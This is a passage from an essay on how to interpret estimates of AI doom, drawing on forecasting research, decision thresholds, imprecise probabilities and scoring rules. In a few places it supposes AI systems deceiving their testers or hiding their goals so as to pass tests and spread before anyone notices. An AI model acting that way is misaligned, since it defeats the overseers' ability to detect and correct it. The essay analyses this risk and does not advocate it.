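Mark Lowenthal later raised Kent's doubt about sharp distinctions in a standard textbook on intelligence, asking what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this doubt in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by the American intelligence community. The forecasts covered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would set off a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

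The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a broad bin and checked whether this made the forecasts less accurate. If the finer distinctions were only noise, it should not have. With two bins, 60 and 80 percent both become 75. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared distance between forecasts and outcomes, so lower is better. A forecast of 60 percent scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 or 0.64.

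| Number of equal bins | Average worsening, all forecasters | Average worsening, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 31% | 562% |
| Three | 12% | 236% |
| Seven | 1.9% | 40% |

The percentage losses for superforecasters look large partly because their scores were already close to zero, so a small absolute loss is a large percentage. Most of the loss also came at the ends of the scale. With seven bins, superforecasters' scores worsened by 86 percent on forecasts near 0 or 100, but by 7 percent in the bin that contains 60 and 16 percent in the bin that contains 80. For all forecasters, the losses in those two bins were about 2 and 4 percent.

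When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts into bins, the forecasters as a group needed about six bins on a typical question, each about 16 points wide, to avoid a detectable loss of accuracy. The average superforecaster needed about eleven. A difference of 20 points is wider than either kind of bin. In a tournament, someone who says 60 percent whenever 80 is right will have an expected Brier score of 0.20 instead of 0.16, which is 25 percent worse. That is close to what the average forecaster lost when forecasts were rounded into two bins.

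So people can learn to tell 60 from 80 percent by judgement alone, even for messy political events. It's much less clear that anybody can do it for AI takeover. The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and none of the questions looked several years ahead. Precision helped across the time spans in the data, but the year 2100 is much further away than any of those. Forecasters in the tournament could also get a rough starting figure from precedents, such as earlier elections and nuclear tests.

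Practice seems to matter as well. Forecasters could use more bins if they had better scores, had answered more questions, had taken an hour's training in probability or worked in a team. Education, numeracy and style of thinking made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for accuracy. Someone with a p(doom) gets no practice at all on events of that kind. And the regression in the study implies that a typical man outside the superforecasters, working alone and without training, could use only about three bins. Each of those is 33 points wide, so the whole distance between Julia and Karim would fit inside one. (The test was deliberately cautious, and it detects small losses less easily for people who made few forecasts, so the real number may be higher.)

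### Asking the same person again

A person's own answers may also vary by as much as 20 points. To be coherent, Julia must give the same number next week if she learns nothing new, but people often don't. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) cites experiments in which people judged the probability of the same event differently on different occasions, with no new information.

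In *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, Sundh, Zhu and colleagues explain this by supposing that people call to mind a handful of remembered or imagined cases and report roughly the share in which the event happens. If p is the share among all the cases a person could call to mind, and they think of N of them, the variance of their answers is p(1 − p)/N. Answers should then vary most near 50 percent and least near 0 and 100, as researchers have found.

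Suppose that each time somebody asks Julia for her probability of an AI takeover, she imagines five futures, and that 70 percent of the futures she could imagine end in takeover. She says 60 percent if three of the five do, and 80 percent if four do. Her answers would have a standard deviation of about 20 points, and two of them would differ by at least 20 points 73 percent of the time. The answers of two people with the same views would differ as often. Sundh and colleagues conclude from their experiments that people rely on a small number of cases but also adjust the result towards 50 percent. With a mild adjustment of this kind, three and four takeovers out of five would become 57 and 71 percent, which narrows the gap from 20 points to 14.

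People with a settled public p(doom) can remember what they said last time, which makes them look steadier than they otherwise would. When Christiano published his separate figures in 2023, he wrote that he gives different numbers on different days, perhaps 50 percent, then 66, then 33, and usually not because of new evidence. He told readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure. Going from 33 to 66 percent multiplies the odds by about four, which is a bigger change than the difference between Julia's estimate and Karim's.

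The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts that 264 members of its LEAP panel made in summer 2025 and again about nine months later. They rated how much AI will have changed society by 2040, not the chance of doom, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Between the two surveys, 74 percent changed their rating by no more than one level, 15 percent raised it by more than one level and 11 percent lowered it by more than one.

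It's hard to say how much of this is noise. AI advanced quickly in those months, and the average forecast rose among both experts and superforecasters, so many of those who raised theirs were probably responding to news. News is a less obvious explanation for the people whose forecasts fell by more than a level while the average was rising, although some may have drawn a different lesson from the same events. Repeating the survey after a week, before much could have happened, would better separate noise from responses to news, if the panelists had forgotten their first answers.

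### Where the gap would change a decision

The difference between 60 and 80 percent matters most directly if Julia and Karim would choose differently because of it. Suppose they have to decide whether humanity should build superintelligence, and that 60 and 80 percent are their probabilities of doom if it does. Let G be the gain if it goes well and L the loss if it ends in doom, both compared with not building it. With a probability of doom p, building is worthwhile on average when

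(1 − p) × G > p × L, which means p < G/(G + L).

If the gain is three times the loss, the threshold is 3/4, or 75 percent, which falls between the two estimates. If the loss is nineteen times the gain, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 percent. The table shows the expected value of building in each case, with the smaller of G and L set to 1.

| | G = 3, L = 1 (threshold 75%) | G = 1, L = 19 (threshold 5%) |
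|---|---|---|
| Julia, 60% | 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = +0.6 | 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 19 = −11 |
| Karim, 80% | 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 | 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 19 = −15 |

In the first case, Julia would build and Karim wouldn't. In the second, both would refuse, and neither would change that decision on hearing the other's estimate. More generally, they choose differently only when the gain is between 1.5 and 4 times the loss. Those multiples are the odds of doom at 60 and 80 percent.

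Few people would have a threshold for refusing to build superintelligence that falls between a 60 and an 80 percent chance of doom. If doom costs humanity the future it would have had without superintelligence, Julia and Karim would decide differently only if they think a good outcome would make the future between two and a half and five times as good. Anyone who thinks no gain could outweigh the loss of everyone alive has a threshold of 50 percent or lower and would refuse on either estimate. Someone who expects a good outcome to make the future a thousand times as good has a threshold of 99.9 percent and would go ahead on either.

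Even estimates separated by much more evidence can support similar policies. A reader commenting on Hanania's article argues that a 2 percent and a 17 percent chance of extinction both call for much the same response, an effort to cut the risk by a few orders of magnitude. The odds for those two figures differ by a factor of ten. PauseAI also tells visitors to its website that they probably favour restrictions on AI companies whatever their p(doom). That seems right for anybody between Julia and Karim, though not for people like LeCun, whose estimate is below almost any threshold.

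According to the same comment, in many of the futures where humanity survives, AI never becomes powerful enough to do great harm, so it can't cure every disease either. If half of Julia's 40 percent chance of survival is like this, only 20 percent brings the gain. With a gain three times the loss, her expected gain is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which equals her expected loss, so she no longer has a reason to build.

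Decisions about how much to do are more sensitive to the gap, but only moderately. The benefit of a precaution that removes a fixed fraction of the risk is a third larger at 80 percent than at 60. The person in the earlier example, who has $100 for now and $100 for later but may not live to spend the second $100, should spend $143 now at 60 percent and $167 at 80.

A choice between two dangers is the clearest case in which estimates of 60 and 80 percent lead to opposite actions. Suppose Julia and Karim run a laboratory together and believe that if they don't build superintelligence, a less careful rival will. Julia now thinks the rival's system would have a 60 percent chance of taking over, and Karim thinks 80 percent. They agree that the chance for their own system would be 70 percent. If they care only about avoiding takeover, Julia should leave it to the rival, while Karim, who has the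 higher p(doom), should want to build.

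## A high probability and confidence in that probability

Two people who both put the chance of AI doom at 60 percent may differ in how easily new evidence would change their minds. One might have studied AI risk for years and will probably still say 60 percent next year, while the other made up the number on the spot and could abandon it after reading one good article. People use the word "confident" for both the size of an estimate and its firmness, so the two are easy to confuse. Someone who gives doom a 2 percent chance is 98 percent confident that humanity will avoid it, but can still be very unsure of the 2 percent without contradiction.

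### Weight of evidence

The economist John Maynard Keynes described this difference in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). New evidence may raise or lower a probability, he wrote, but "something seems to have increased in either case". He called this the weight of the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains it with two coins. One has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses. Nobody has tossed the other, and it may be biased either way. A 50 percent probability of heads seems right for both coins, but much more evidence supports that number for the first.

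The philosopher Brian Skyrms described the difference as one of resilience. A credence is resilient if new evidence would hardly change it. Suppose every possible bias was equally likely to begin with, and the hundred tosses gave exactly 50 heads. One more head would raise the probability of heads on that coin's next toss from 50 to 50.5 percent, whereas a single head on the untossed coin would raise its probability from 50 to 67 percent.

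A credence can be resilient to some kinds of evidence and not to others. A pessimist who already expects AI to improve quickly will hardly change their p(doom) when another impressive model comes out, but might halve it if researchers found a reliable way to check an AI system's goals. Resilience isn't always a good sign, since a person's credences can also be resilient because they ignore all new evidence. It helps to ask people both what would change their estimate and what they based it on.

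### Two people at 60 percent

Suppose a company builds many AI systems of a new type. Each has the same unknown chance of deceiving its testers, independently of the others. Lena and Milan both say there is a 60 percent probability that the next one will deceive its testers.

We can describe their uncertainty about the underlying chance with a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is. It has two parameters, a and b, and its average is a ÷ (a + b). Each deceptive system observed adds one to a, and each honest system adds one to b. Lena's distribution is Beta(6, 4), as though she had seen about ten systems, and Milan's is Beta(600, 400), as though he had seen about a thousand. The company then tests five systems, and all are honest.

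| | Lena | Milan |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution before the tests | Beta(6, 4) | Beta(600, 400) |
| Average | 60% | 60% |
| Standard deviation | 15 points | 1.5 points |
| Distribution after five honest systems | Beta(6, 9) | Beta(600, 405) |
| New average | 6 ÷ 15 = 40% | 600 ÷ 1,005 = 59.7% |
| Honest systems in a row needed to fall below 50% | 3 | 201 |

Suppose Lena and Milan had to decide before the tests whether to use the next system. An honest system would earn the company $100 million, and a deceptive one would cost it $100 million. If the chance of deception is x, using the system is worth 100(1 − x) − 100x, or 100 − 200x, million dollars on average. This is a straight-line function of x, so its average depends only on the average value of x and not on how spread out each person's distribution is. That average is 0.6 for both people, so both would expect a loss of $20 million and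 refuse to use the system.

The spread does matter if they can test five other systems before deciding. Milan shouldn't pay anything for the tests, because he would refuse to use the system whatever they showed. Lena would change her mind if at most one of the five was deceptive:

- With none deceptive, which she thinks has a 2.8 percent probability, her estimate falls to 40 percent, and using the system is worth $20 million.
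- With one deceptive, which has a 10.5 percent probability, her estimate falls to 47 percent, and using it is worth $6.7 million.

The tests are therefore worth about $1.3 million to her (0.028 × $20 million + 0.105 × $6.7 million). Similarly, a loosely held p(doom) of 60 percent is a better reason to pay for research than a firmly held one, provided the results could arrive in time to change a decision. This assumes that Milan's firmness comes from evidence. If he is merely stubborn, he will turn down tests he needs.

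Many people don't choose by the average alone. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 marbles, 30 red and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely, but many of them would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", which suggests the opposite. No single set of probabilities fits both preferences. People seem to prefer bets with known odds, even though the resilience of a credence has no effect on a bet's expected value. Some economists suspect that these people are just being careful, because in real life a person who offers a bet with unknown odds may have rigged it.

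### A range in place of one number

Philosophers such as Isaac Levi and James Joyce would represent thin evidence with a range of credences. The coin with a record of a hundred tosses gets 50 percent, while the untossed coin gets the whole range from 0 to 100. The range is like a committee whose members each have an exact credence but disagree. George could place takeover only somewhere between 55 and 85 red balls in 100, perhaps because he couldn't examine his own beliefs closely enough. Levi and Joyce make the stronger claim that even someone with unlimited powers of reasoning should sometimes have a range, because the evidence supports nothing more exact.

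However, the width of a range doesn't measure the weight of evidence. If two equally reliable witnesses tell you that a coin is biased, one towards heads and the other towards tails, you have more evidence than before but may still need a wide range. The same could happen to someone who has read widely about AI risk and found good arguments on both sides.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person would always have an exact credence. He imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How likely is it that the next object is toothpaste too? No particular number seems right, and a range such as 10 to 80 percent seems natural. But Elga thinks nobody can explain how a range should guide a person's choices. Suppose a bookmaker tells someone with this range that he will offer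 two bets, one right after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if the next object is toothpaste and wins $15 if it isn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if the next object is toothpaste and loses $10 if it isn't.

Anyone who takes both bets is certain to make $5, so a person who cares only about money shouldn't refuse both. Such a person with an exact probability will never refuse both, because Bet A is profitable on average at any probability below 60 percent and Bet B at any probability above 40 percent. For someone whose range is 10 to 80 percent, each bet is profitable on average at some probabilities in the range and unprofitable at others. If that makes it reasonable to refuse each bet, the person could reasonably refuse both and miss out on a certain $5.

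Elga considers several rules that would prevent this. The person could bet as though their credence were the midpoint, 45 percent, but then they would value a ticket that pays $100 if the item is toothpaste at exactly $45, which is the kind of precision the range was meant to avoid. They could narrow their range after every choice to fit what they chose, but then putting on a raincoat would make them more confident of rain. Or they could always take Bet B if they have refused Bet A. Elga objects that Bet B pays the same whether or not the bookmaker offered Bet A first, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently.

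Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga assumes too much about what rationality requires, and that someone who uses ranges of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. Jake Chandler shows that at least one theory of ranges satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend against Elga a cautious rule under which a person judges each option by its expected value at the least favourable probability in the range, then chooses the option with the highest value.

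It seems that a person who follows this rule would accept both bets if they think ahead. At its least favourable probability, Bet A is worth 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 15, or −$5, and Bet B is worth −$7.50, so the person would refuse either bet on its own. But once they hold Bet A, adding Bet B turns a gamble into a certain $5, so they would add it. When the bookmaker offers Bet A, they therefore know that accepting it will lead to $5 and refusing it will lead to nothing, so they accept both.

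The rule people use to act on a range for p(doom) can change their decision. Suppose George's range of 55 to 85 percent is for doom if humanity builds superintelligence. He thinks the gain from success is three times the loss from doom, so building is worthwhile if the probability of doom is below 75 percent. Under the cautious rule, he should refuse to build, because he should decide as though the probability were 85 percent. If he uses the midpoint, 70 percent, he should build. A more permissive rule would allow either choice.

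Even if Elga is right, his argument gives us no reason to trust an exact p(doom). It concerns perfectly rational people, and he accepts that the same evidence may allow more than one exact credence. For a real person with little evidence, a range may still be the more honest answer.

### Uncertainty as a reason for a lower estimate

People often call a high p(doom) overconfident because the future is hard to predict. Their argument seems to have three premises:

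1. People are bad at predicting the effects of new technology, so a model of the future that predicts AI doom is unreliable.
2. Someone with an unreliable model should move their estimate from the model's answer towards what they would believe without it.
3. Without the model, they should think doom is very unlikely.

Most pessimists could accept the first two premises, so the argument depends on the third. Suppose Lena's model gives doom a 95 percent probability, and she puts 70 percent of her trust in it. Her overall estimate is 0.7 × 95 percent plus 0.3 times the probability she would give doom without the model. If she would otherwise say 1 percent, her overall estimate is about 67 percent. But if she would otherwise say 99 percent, it is about 96 percent, so her doubts about the model make her slightly more pessimistic.

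Even with all three premises, Lena's estimate falls to 10 percent only if she doubts the model so strongly that she puts less than a tenth of her trust in it. A listener who accepts 30 percent but finds 90 percent overconfident should also consider that going from a starting point of 0.1 percent to 30 percent takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 430, while going from 30 to 90 percent takes a ratio of only 21.

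Whether a probability is overconfident depends on how far it is from a reasonable starting point, not on how close it is to 100 percent. A person who gives an unknown blogger a 55 percent chance of becoming the next American president seems wildly overconfident, even though 55 percent is close to even, because we would expect a number near zero. So someone who calls a 60 percent probability of doom overconfident is assuming that the right starting point is low.

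Pessimists reply that uncertainty lowers the estimate only when things go well by default. Flights do, because engineers have had decades to make aircraft safe, and a crash usually takes several unrelated failures at once. A person who knows nothing about a particular flight should expect it to land safely. But a long computer program that nobody has run before will probably crash, and not knowing where the bugs are is no reason to think it will work. Similarly, if a company's head of security thinks its computers are almost certainly insecure, the company wouldn't be reassured to hear that this person doesn't fully understand them.

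If superintelligence is like the new program, most surprises will be bad, because a safety plan has to rely on assumptions about what the AI will be like. Some surprises could still help. A pessimist whose model puts the probability of doom at 99 percent might list an unexpected treaty, faster progress in safety research and a long delay before powerful AI arrives, judge that such surprises have a 10 percent chance of saving humanity, and lower the estimate to about 90 percent. That estimate accounts for uncertainty and is still very high. Challenging the 10 percent would be more useful than reminding the pessimist that the future is uncertain.

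### Whether several things must go wrong together

Optimists answer that doom is more like a plane crash, because it requires several failures together. Somebody has to build a sufficiently powerful AI system, its goals have to be badly wrong, the tests have to miss this, and nobody can stop it afterwards. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to sell products that do what customers want, and most technologies that people have developed for profit have turned out acceptable or better. In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky argues that luck could be enough to avoid an AI takeover. He thinks this should be our strong default, so that people who reject it have the burden of proof. (He doesn't want anybody to relax. He thinks things could go many different ways, which is when extra effort helps most.)

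Whether one failure would bring about the others matters more than how many failures there are. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six steps to doom and Soares listed the many steps to survival, but both methods can describe the same future. Failures can be independent, as when a plane flies into bad weather and the pilot has also skipped a checklist. But an AI system clever enough to hide its goals could pass the tests, win people's trust and spread widely before anyone notices. Karnofsky's default is plausible if the failures have separate causes, but much less so if one capability can produce most of them.

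The same uncertainty can also lower one part of an estimate and raise another. Ben gave a 75 percent probability to superintelligence by 2100 and 80 percent to takeover if somebody builds it, or 60 percent overall. Suppose he reads about how badly people have predicted new technology in the past. He might lower his probability of superintelligence to 60 percent, because inventions often take longer than expected, and raise his probability of takeover if somebody builds it to 85 percent, because researchers may understand AI less well than he thought. His overall estimate would then be 51 percent.

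Karnofsky remarked in 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone under 10 percent or over 90, which limits confidence in both directions. The limits are wide, since the odds at 90 percent are 81 times those at 10. But whether they apply to a p(doom) depends on what that probability is conditional on. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) considers a world in which such AI arrives soon, and concludes that the risk of misalignment is serious but not inevitable. If the limits are for that case, a person can accept them and still have a p(doom) below 10 percent. If they think there is a 20 percent probability that such AI arrives soon and a 10 percent probability of takeover if it does, this route adds only 2 percentage points to their total.

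### Why ignorance doesn't mean 50 percent

Ignorance doesn't justify 50 percent for a person who accepts neither default, because the figure depends on how they divide the possibilities. George's 50 percent became 67 when he divided the same possibilities into three instead of two. The problem is worse with quantities. Suppose he knows only that researchers will need between 10 and 100 years to learn how to control superintelligence, and he wants the probability that they finish within 20 years.

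If he treats every number of years from 10 to 100 as equally likely, the probability of finishing within 20 years is 10 ÷ 90, or 11 percent. But he could describe the same ignorance by saying that researchers will solve between 1 and 10 percent of the problem each year. Finishing within 20 years requires at least 5 percent a year. If he treats every speed between 1 and 10 percent as equally likely, the probability is 5 ÷ 9, or 56 percent. He has no more reason to spread his belief evenly over years than over speeds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chandler uses this kind of conflict to argue that no exact credence can represent a complete suspension of judgement.

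Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that rational credences shouldn't depend on irrelevant differences in how someone presents a problem, and that ranges meet this standard better than single numbers do. George could give a range that includes both 11 and 56 percent. But if his committee includes members as firm as Milan, others a thousand times firmer, and so on without limit, no amount of evidence will bring all their probabilities together. Bradley maintains that many kinds of range avoid this problem.

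Ignorance can also produce a probability close to zero. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, a LessWrong post, discusses two satellites that appear to be on a collision course. Suppose they collide if they pass within 10 metres of each other, and the best estimate of that distance is zero. If the measurement has a standard deviation of 5 metres, the probability of a collision is about 95 percent. If the standard deviation is 100 metres, the probability is 8 percent, and if it is a kilometre, 0.8 percent. Less precise measurements lower the calculated probability without making the satellites any safer.

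The post treats this as an error and concludes that "uncertainty is not evidence". Some commenters reply, I think correctly, that the low number is reasonable because satellites are tiny and most paths through space miss each other. Somebody who knows nothing about tomorrow's lottery numbers can still be almost sure of not winning. But the 0.8 percent isn't resilient, since a better measurement could raise it to 95 percent. An engineer who took it for a sign of safety might make the bad mistake of skipping that measurement.

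People disagree about which AI outcome is like the collision. Optimists think doom needs an unusual combination of events, so not knowing the details should put our probability of doom close to zero. Pessimists think a good future is the unlikely outcome, because most of the goals a superintelligence might have would leave no room for people. In their view, the same lack of knowledge should put our probability of doom close to 100%.

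### Averaging over models of the future

One person may take several of these pictures seriously at once. Suppose Nora gives a 5 percent probability to a model in which doom is practically certain, 70 percent to one in which the risk is 1 percent, and 25 percent to one in which it is practically zero. By the rules of probability, her overall credence is the average of the models' risks, weighted by how likely she thinks each model is:

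0.05 × 100 + 0.70 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 5.7 percent.

Almost all of a person's p(doom) can come from a model she thinks is probably wrong. If she gives a 5 percent chance to a model in which doom is nearly certain, that model adds almost 5 percentage points to her p(doom). This isn't a mistake, because p(doom) is her probability that doom will happen, whichever model is right.

"Dissolving AI Risk", a 2022 essay written for a prize from the Future Fund, a charitable foundation, summarised such uncertainty differently. It combined people's estimates for the separate steps to an AI catastrophe into many artificial forecasts. About a third of these put the risk below 1 percent, and about 8 percent put it above 35 percent. The headline figure was 1.6 percent, the geometric mean of the odds. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean of the same forecasts was 9.65 percent, six times as high.

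The geometric mean of two odds is the square root of their product. Suppose Nora thinks the true chance of an event is equally likely to be 1 percent or 49 percent. The odds are 0.010 and 0.961, and their geometric mean is 0.099, which is a probability of about 9 percent. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is 25 percent.

Only the arithmetic mean gives her the right odds for a bet. Suppose a bet wins $80 if the event happens and loses $20 if it doesn't. In 200 such situations, we would expect the chance to be 1 percent in 100 of them and 49 percent in the other 100, so the event would happen about 1 + 49 = 50 times. If she bet every time, she would win about $4,000 and lose about $3,000. If she used 9 percent, she would turn down this profitable bet.

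The geometric mean of odds also depends on how a person divides their uncertainty. A commenter on the essay suggested three ways to divide a 10 percent risk between two possible worlds. All three have the same arithmetic mean, but their geometric means of odds differ.

| Division of the risk | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Half on 9.9%, half on 10.1% | 10% | 10% |
| Half on 1%, half on 19% | 10% | 4.6% |
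| One-tenth on 99.1%, nine-tenths on 0.1% | 10% | 0.3% |

The geometric mean is the centre of the models' estimates on a log-odds scale. It is roughly what a typical model implies, which is useful to know but isn't the probability of doom. A single model with zero risk makes the geometric mean zero, however little weight that model gets. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean for combining different people's opinions, but that is a separate problem from averaging one person's uncertainty.

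The essay's author replied that the essay was not about any single average. If most of the probability is on worlds with little risk and the rest is on a few very dangerous ones, finding out which kind we live in could be valuable. Lena should pay for tests for the same reason. But the commenter pointed out that the division between safe and dangerous worlds has to match something our actions can't change. If nine-tenths of the possible worlds are safe because their governments act wisely, we would be wrong to treat our world as already fixed, because campaigning for wise government can move us from a dangerous world to a safe one.

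The arithmetic mean is only as good as the weights, and people often choose those carelessly. Suppose George has no idea how large some risk is, and spreads his belief evenly over every power of ten from 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ up to certainty. Half of his belief is on risks below 1 in 10⁵⁰, but the average is about 0.43 percent, or 1 in 230. About 99 percent of that average comes from risks above 1 percent, which hold only a fiftieth of his belief. If he had started at 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ instead, the average would have been 1 in 2,300, so his estimate depends on an arbitrary lower limit.

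## What can be tested about a long-run estimate

If George had applied the same method to hundreds of smaller risks, he would soon have noticed that it gave bad answers. Nobody can check a p(doom) this way, because doom happens at most once. Researchers have instead scored the people who give such estimates on their forecasts of nearer events, and have looked for evidence that anyone can make accurate forecasts decades ahead on other subjects.

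### What it takes to score a forecaster

Forecasters are calibrated if the events they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. Nobody can be calibrated on a single forecast, and a short record can mislead. If a perfectly calibrated person makes ten forecasts of 70 percent, the share that come true will typically differ from 70 percent by about 14 points through luck alone, and by about 1.4 points if they make a thousand.

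Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful, either. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A useful forecaster also gives higher probabilities on the days when it does rain, a skill called refinement. Calibration and refinement both improve a forecaster's Brier score.

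The Brier score is also "proper", which means that people get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. Suppose someone thinks an event is 70 percent likely. If they say so, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If they say 50 or 90 percent, it is 0.25, which is worse. A rule that used the distance between forecast and outcome instead of its square would reward exaggeration, because the same person would expect a distance of 0.42 if they said 70 percent and 0.30 if they said 100. The logarithmic score is proper too. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability a person gave to what happened, so anyone who gave zero to an event that then occurs gets an infinite penalty.

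All these rules need many outcomes. It would take about thirty events to separate Julia's 60 percent from Karim's 80. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), who run forecasting tournaments themselves, call such tournaments misaligned with the goal of producing useful forecasts about existential risk. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, they explain that feedback on accuracy is slow and good stand-ins for the final outcome are hard to find.

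A single outcome can still count heavily against an extreme estimate with a near deadline. If someone puts the probability of extinction by 2035 at 99.9 percent and humanity is still here in 2036, that outcome favours an estimate of 30 percent over theirs by 700 to 1 (0.7 ÷ 0.001). The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against p(doom), therefore goes too far in calling such probabilities unfalsifiable by nature. It is right about its own example, an estimate of 30 percent, because neither outcome would be strong evidence against it.

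### Past cases, theory and track record

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reissued 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a theory, or a record of good judgement. If none of these works for AI doom, they argue, governments shouldn't base policy on the numbers.

Past cases are a good basis for estimating risk in car insurance. An insurer looks at similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by only 20 percent or so depending on which drivers count as similar. Choosing similar cases is harder for political events. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro, forecasters could treat the case as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and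 deadly accidents as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these provides any evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

Forecasters do reason from past cases, and the cases they choose explain some of their disagreement. In the collaboration between concerned and sceptical forecasters, the sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both patterns are real, and there is no agreed way to decide which one AI fits. People can use past cases to support an estimate, but not to derive a number that a sceptic would have to accept.

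The premise about theory is harder to dispute. Scientists can estimate the risk that an asteroid will cause human extinction, even though this has never happened, because they have counted thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. They also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. We have no comparable way to get from what we know about today's AI systems to the probability of a takeover. Carlsmith's six steps have the form of a model, but every input is a person's judgement.

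We can still test the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone who has predicted elections very accurately and now announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The record wouldn't make us believe the announcement, because skill at predicting elections has no obvious bearing on aliens.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no record could reveal a habit of exaggerating tiny risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same, but reports 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower. By their calculation, each forecaster would have to make around a hundred million forecasts before we could be 95 percent sure that the first would have the better logarithmic score. With the Brier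 score, each would need about a trillion.

These numbers are so large mainly because of the set-up, in which the two people forecast different events and 99 percent of the events are too likely for the bad habit to matter. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out and about a hundred thousand forecasts are enough under either rule. If all the events have true probabilities below 1 percent, about a thousand are enough. A simpler test needs only one forecaster. Suppose someone says 1 percent for each of 300 independent events, and none of them happens. If 1 percent were right, the probability of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so we would have good reason to suspect the forecasts are too high.

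Researchers could detect a habit of exaggerating small risks by asking people about a few hundred rare events. They would still need a reason to think that someone who exaggerates the risk of dam failures also exaggerates the risk from AI. The habit matters when choosing between estimates like 1 percent and one in a million, but it has little bearing on whether 60 percent is too high.

Proper scoring rules don't bias estimates upward, though Narayanan and Kapoor suspect they do. Since the logarithmic score sets no limit on the penalty for a forecast of zero if the event happens, they think a forecaster who has only a range in mind will rationally report the high end. But as they explain in a footnote, a forecaster gets the best expected score under a proper rule by reporting the mean of the range. As we saw in Nora's case, the mean is also the right probability to bet on, even when a small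 chance of great danger pulls it far above the middle of the range.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim

Narayanan and Kapoor argue only that governments should not use forecasts of AI doom to justify restricting what people do. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events, and they accept that the forecasts may be worthwhile as research or help companies make private decisions. Some critics have assumed a broader conclusion. In *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the podcast *Doom Debates* dismissed the essay as a simple misunderstanding of Bayesian reasoning.

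In the preface they added in 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor also say that they aren't accusing forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and that they don't expect to stop safety advocates from using probabilities. Narayanan advises LEAP, the expert panel, and thinks it is extremely valuable. He and Kapoor want more forecasts that people can eventually check, such as forecasts of AI's effect on jobs.

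### Whether a decision needs a number

The usual reply is that people who decide under uncertainty act on a probability whether or not they state one. Suppose a government could spend $10 billion on a precaution that removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe, and it values avoiding the catastrophe at $100 trillion. If the probability of the catastrophe is p, the precaution is worth 0.1 × p × $100 trillion, which is more than it costs if p is above 0.1 percent. A government that goes by expected value and still refuses to pay is acting as though p were below 0.1 percent.

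This reply is correct but doesn't justify relying on p(doom), because most decisions imply only that a probability is above or below some threshold. Officials who bought the precaution might think the risk is 0.2 percent or 90 percent. They may also have other ways to decide. The Cosmos Institute points out that governments prepare for pandemics without an agreed probability of the next one. They can fund several approaches at once, start with cheap, easily reversed measures, and spend more when specific warning signs appear. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk from AI were negligible.

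That advice works only for measures that require little sacrifice. A long halt to AI development would be a terrible idea if the risk were one in a million, but might be clearly right if it were 50 percent. A government that considers only policies that are worthwhile at negligible risk has ruled out the halt in advance, just as it would if it knew the risk was low. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander replied in a comment that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. If nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how anyone could be confident that a restriction raises it.

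Their best defence is the political principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Under this principle, only those who want restrictions have to justify their numbers. Someone could accept it and still privately believe that doom is likely, while someone else could reject it on the grounds that AI companies are imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it. Their disagreement would then be about who carries the burden of proof, and better forecasting wouldn't resolve it.

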